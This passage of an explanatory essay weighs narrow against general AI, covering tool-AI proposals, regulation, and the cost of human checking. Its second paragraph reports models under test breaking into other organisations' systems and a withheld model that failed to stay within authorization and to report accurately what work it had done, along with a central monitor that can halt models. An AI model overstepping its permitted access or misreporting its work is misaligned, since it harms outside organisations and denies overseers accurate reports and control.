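Another advantage of narrow systems is that they are limited in what they can do wrong. A traffic light controller can cause an accident, but it can't break into a company's computers. A general agent with internet access might be able to, so people have to restrict it with instructions, monitoring and isolation.

In 2026 those restrictions sometimes failed. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents in which models under test got into other organisations' systems online, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In late September OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed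 only after cutting off their internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra to customers instead on 17 November.

Such delays are a drawback of generality. The cost per case doesn't include them or the burden of the precautions. Infobae describes a new central system at OpenAI that monitors its models' activity and can stop them, and stricter limits on help with cybersecurity. OpenAI admits that the limits obstruct some legitimate research.

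The delay probably did customers little harm, since they could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Regulators and companies also withdraw narrow systems, as Waymo's recalls showed. But a fault in a widely used general model could interrupt customer support, engineering and police reports on the same day, while a fault in a driverless taxi affects only driverless taxis.

### Could society do without general AI?

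Some people conclude that developers should not build highly general systems at all. Karl von Wendt's essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023) argues that narrow AI could deliver almost all the specific benefits people hope for from artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as new medicines. If that is right, there is little reason to accept the extra danger of a system that could apply its abilities to anything. AlphaFold is the obvious supporting example, since it gave biologists protein shapes without the general abilities that could make a system dangerous.

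Proposals of this kind often use the term *tool AI*. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it for a system that works out an answer and leaves the action to a person, as a map program suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, instead proposes preventing developers from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, partly by limiting how much computing they can use. A system with only one or two of the three could still be very powerful. A driverless car, for example, is autonomous but not general.

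In a 2016 reply to the earlier version, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that tools tend to become agents because employers gain by removing the person who approves each action. The $2.70 limit on checking shows how this can happen. If approving an action costs more than the system saves, a firm has to give up either the system or the approval. A rule that keeps AI as a tool therefore has to bind every competitor, or firms that follow it will lose business to those that don't.

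The more direct reply is that giving up general systems means giving up the automation of jobs with many kinds of rare cases. Specialist systems and programs would handle the common cases and people would handle the rest. In the example where an error costs $50, a ban on general systems would raise the cost from $1.50 to $3.20 per case, or by $1.7 million a year for a million cases. Where an error costs $300, the ban would cost nothing, because the firm would already prefer the program and the person. So at present the loss falls mainly on varied work where errors cost little. It will spread to work where errors cost more if error rates keep falling, and the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on freelance projects suggests that general systems are improving quickly.

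This reply only partly answers von Wendt's examples, because a new medicine helps everyone who needs it, however few jobs AI has automated. A few excellent specialist systems could be worth more than a great deal of cheap office work. But research also has a long tail of unusual tasks, and somebody has to decide which proteins to study and what to do when an experiment gives a strange result.

Relying only on narrow systems is also difficult in practice, because developers now often make them from general ones. Waymo's cars use Gemini, and language models write the kind of program that people specify by hand. If governments banned training general models, many narrow tools would become worse or more expensive. They could keep those tools by banning only the direct use of general models, but every developer would still have a general model in its data centre, where some of the danger lies.

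The case for staying narrow would be much stronger if its supporters could show that specialist systems, with people handling the rare cases, would deliver most of the benefit at an acceptable cost. They would also need a boundary that regulators could enforce and that firms couldn't evade by connecting hundreds of narrow services into something that behaves like a general agent.

Supporters of general AI would have to measure its errors on the rare cases in a particular job, and show that it still costs less than people once an employer has paid for mistakes, checking and delays. None of the tests of paid work does this for a job like policing. They use digital files and don't involve dealing with people who are frightened, lie or change their minds partway through.
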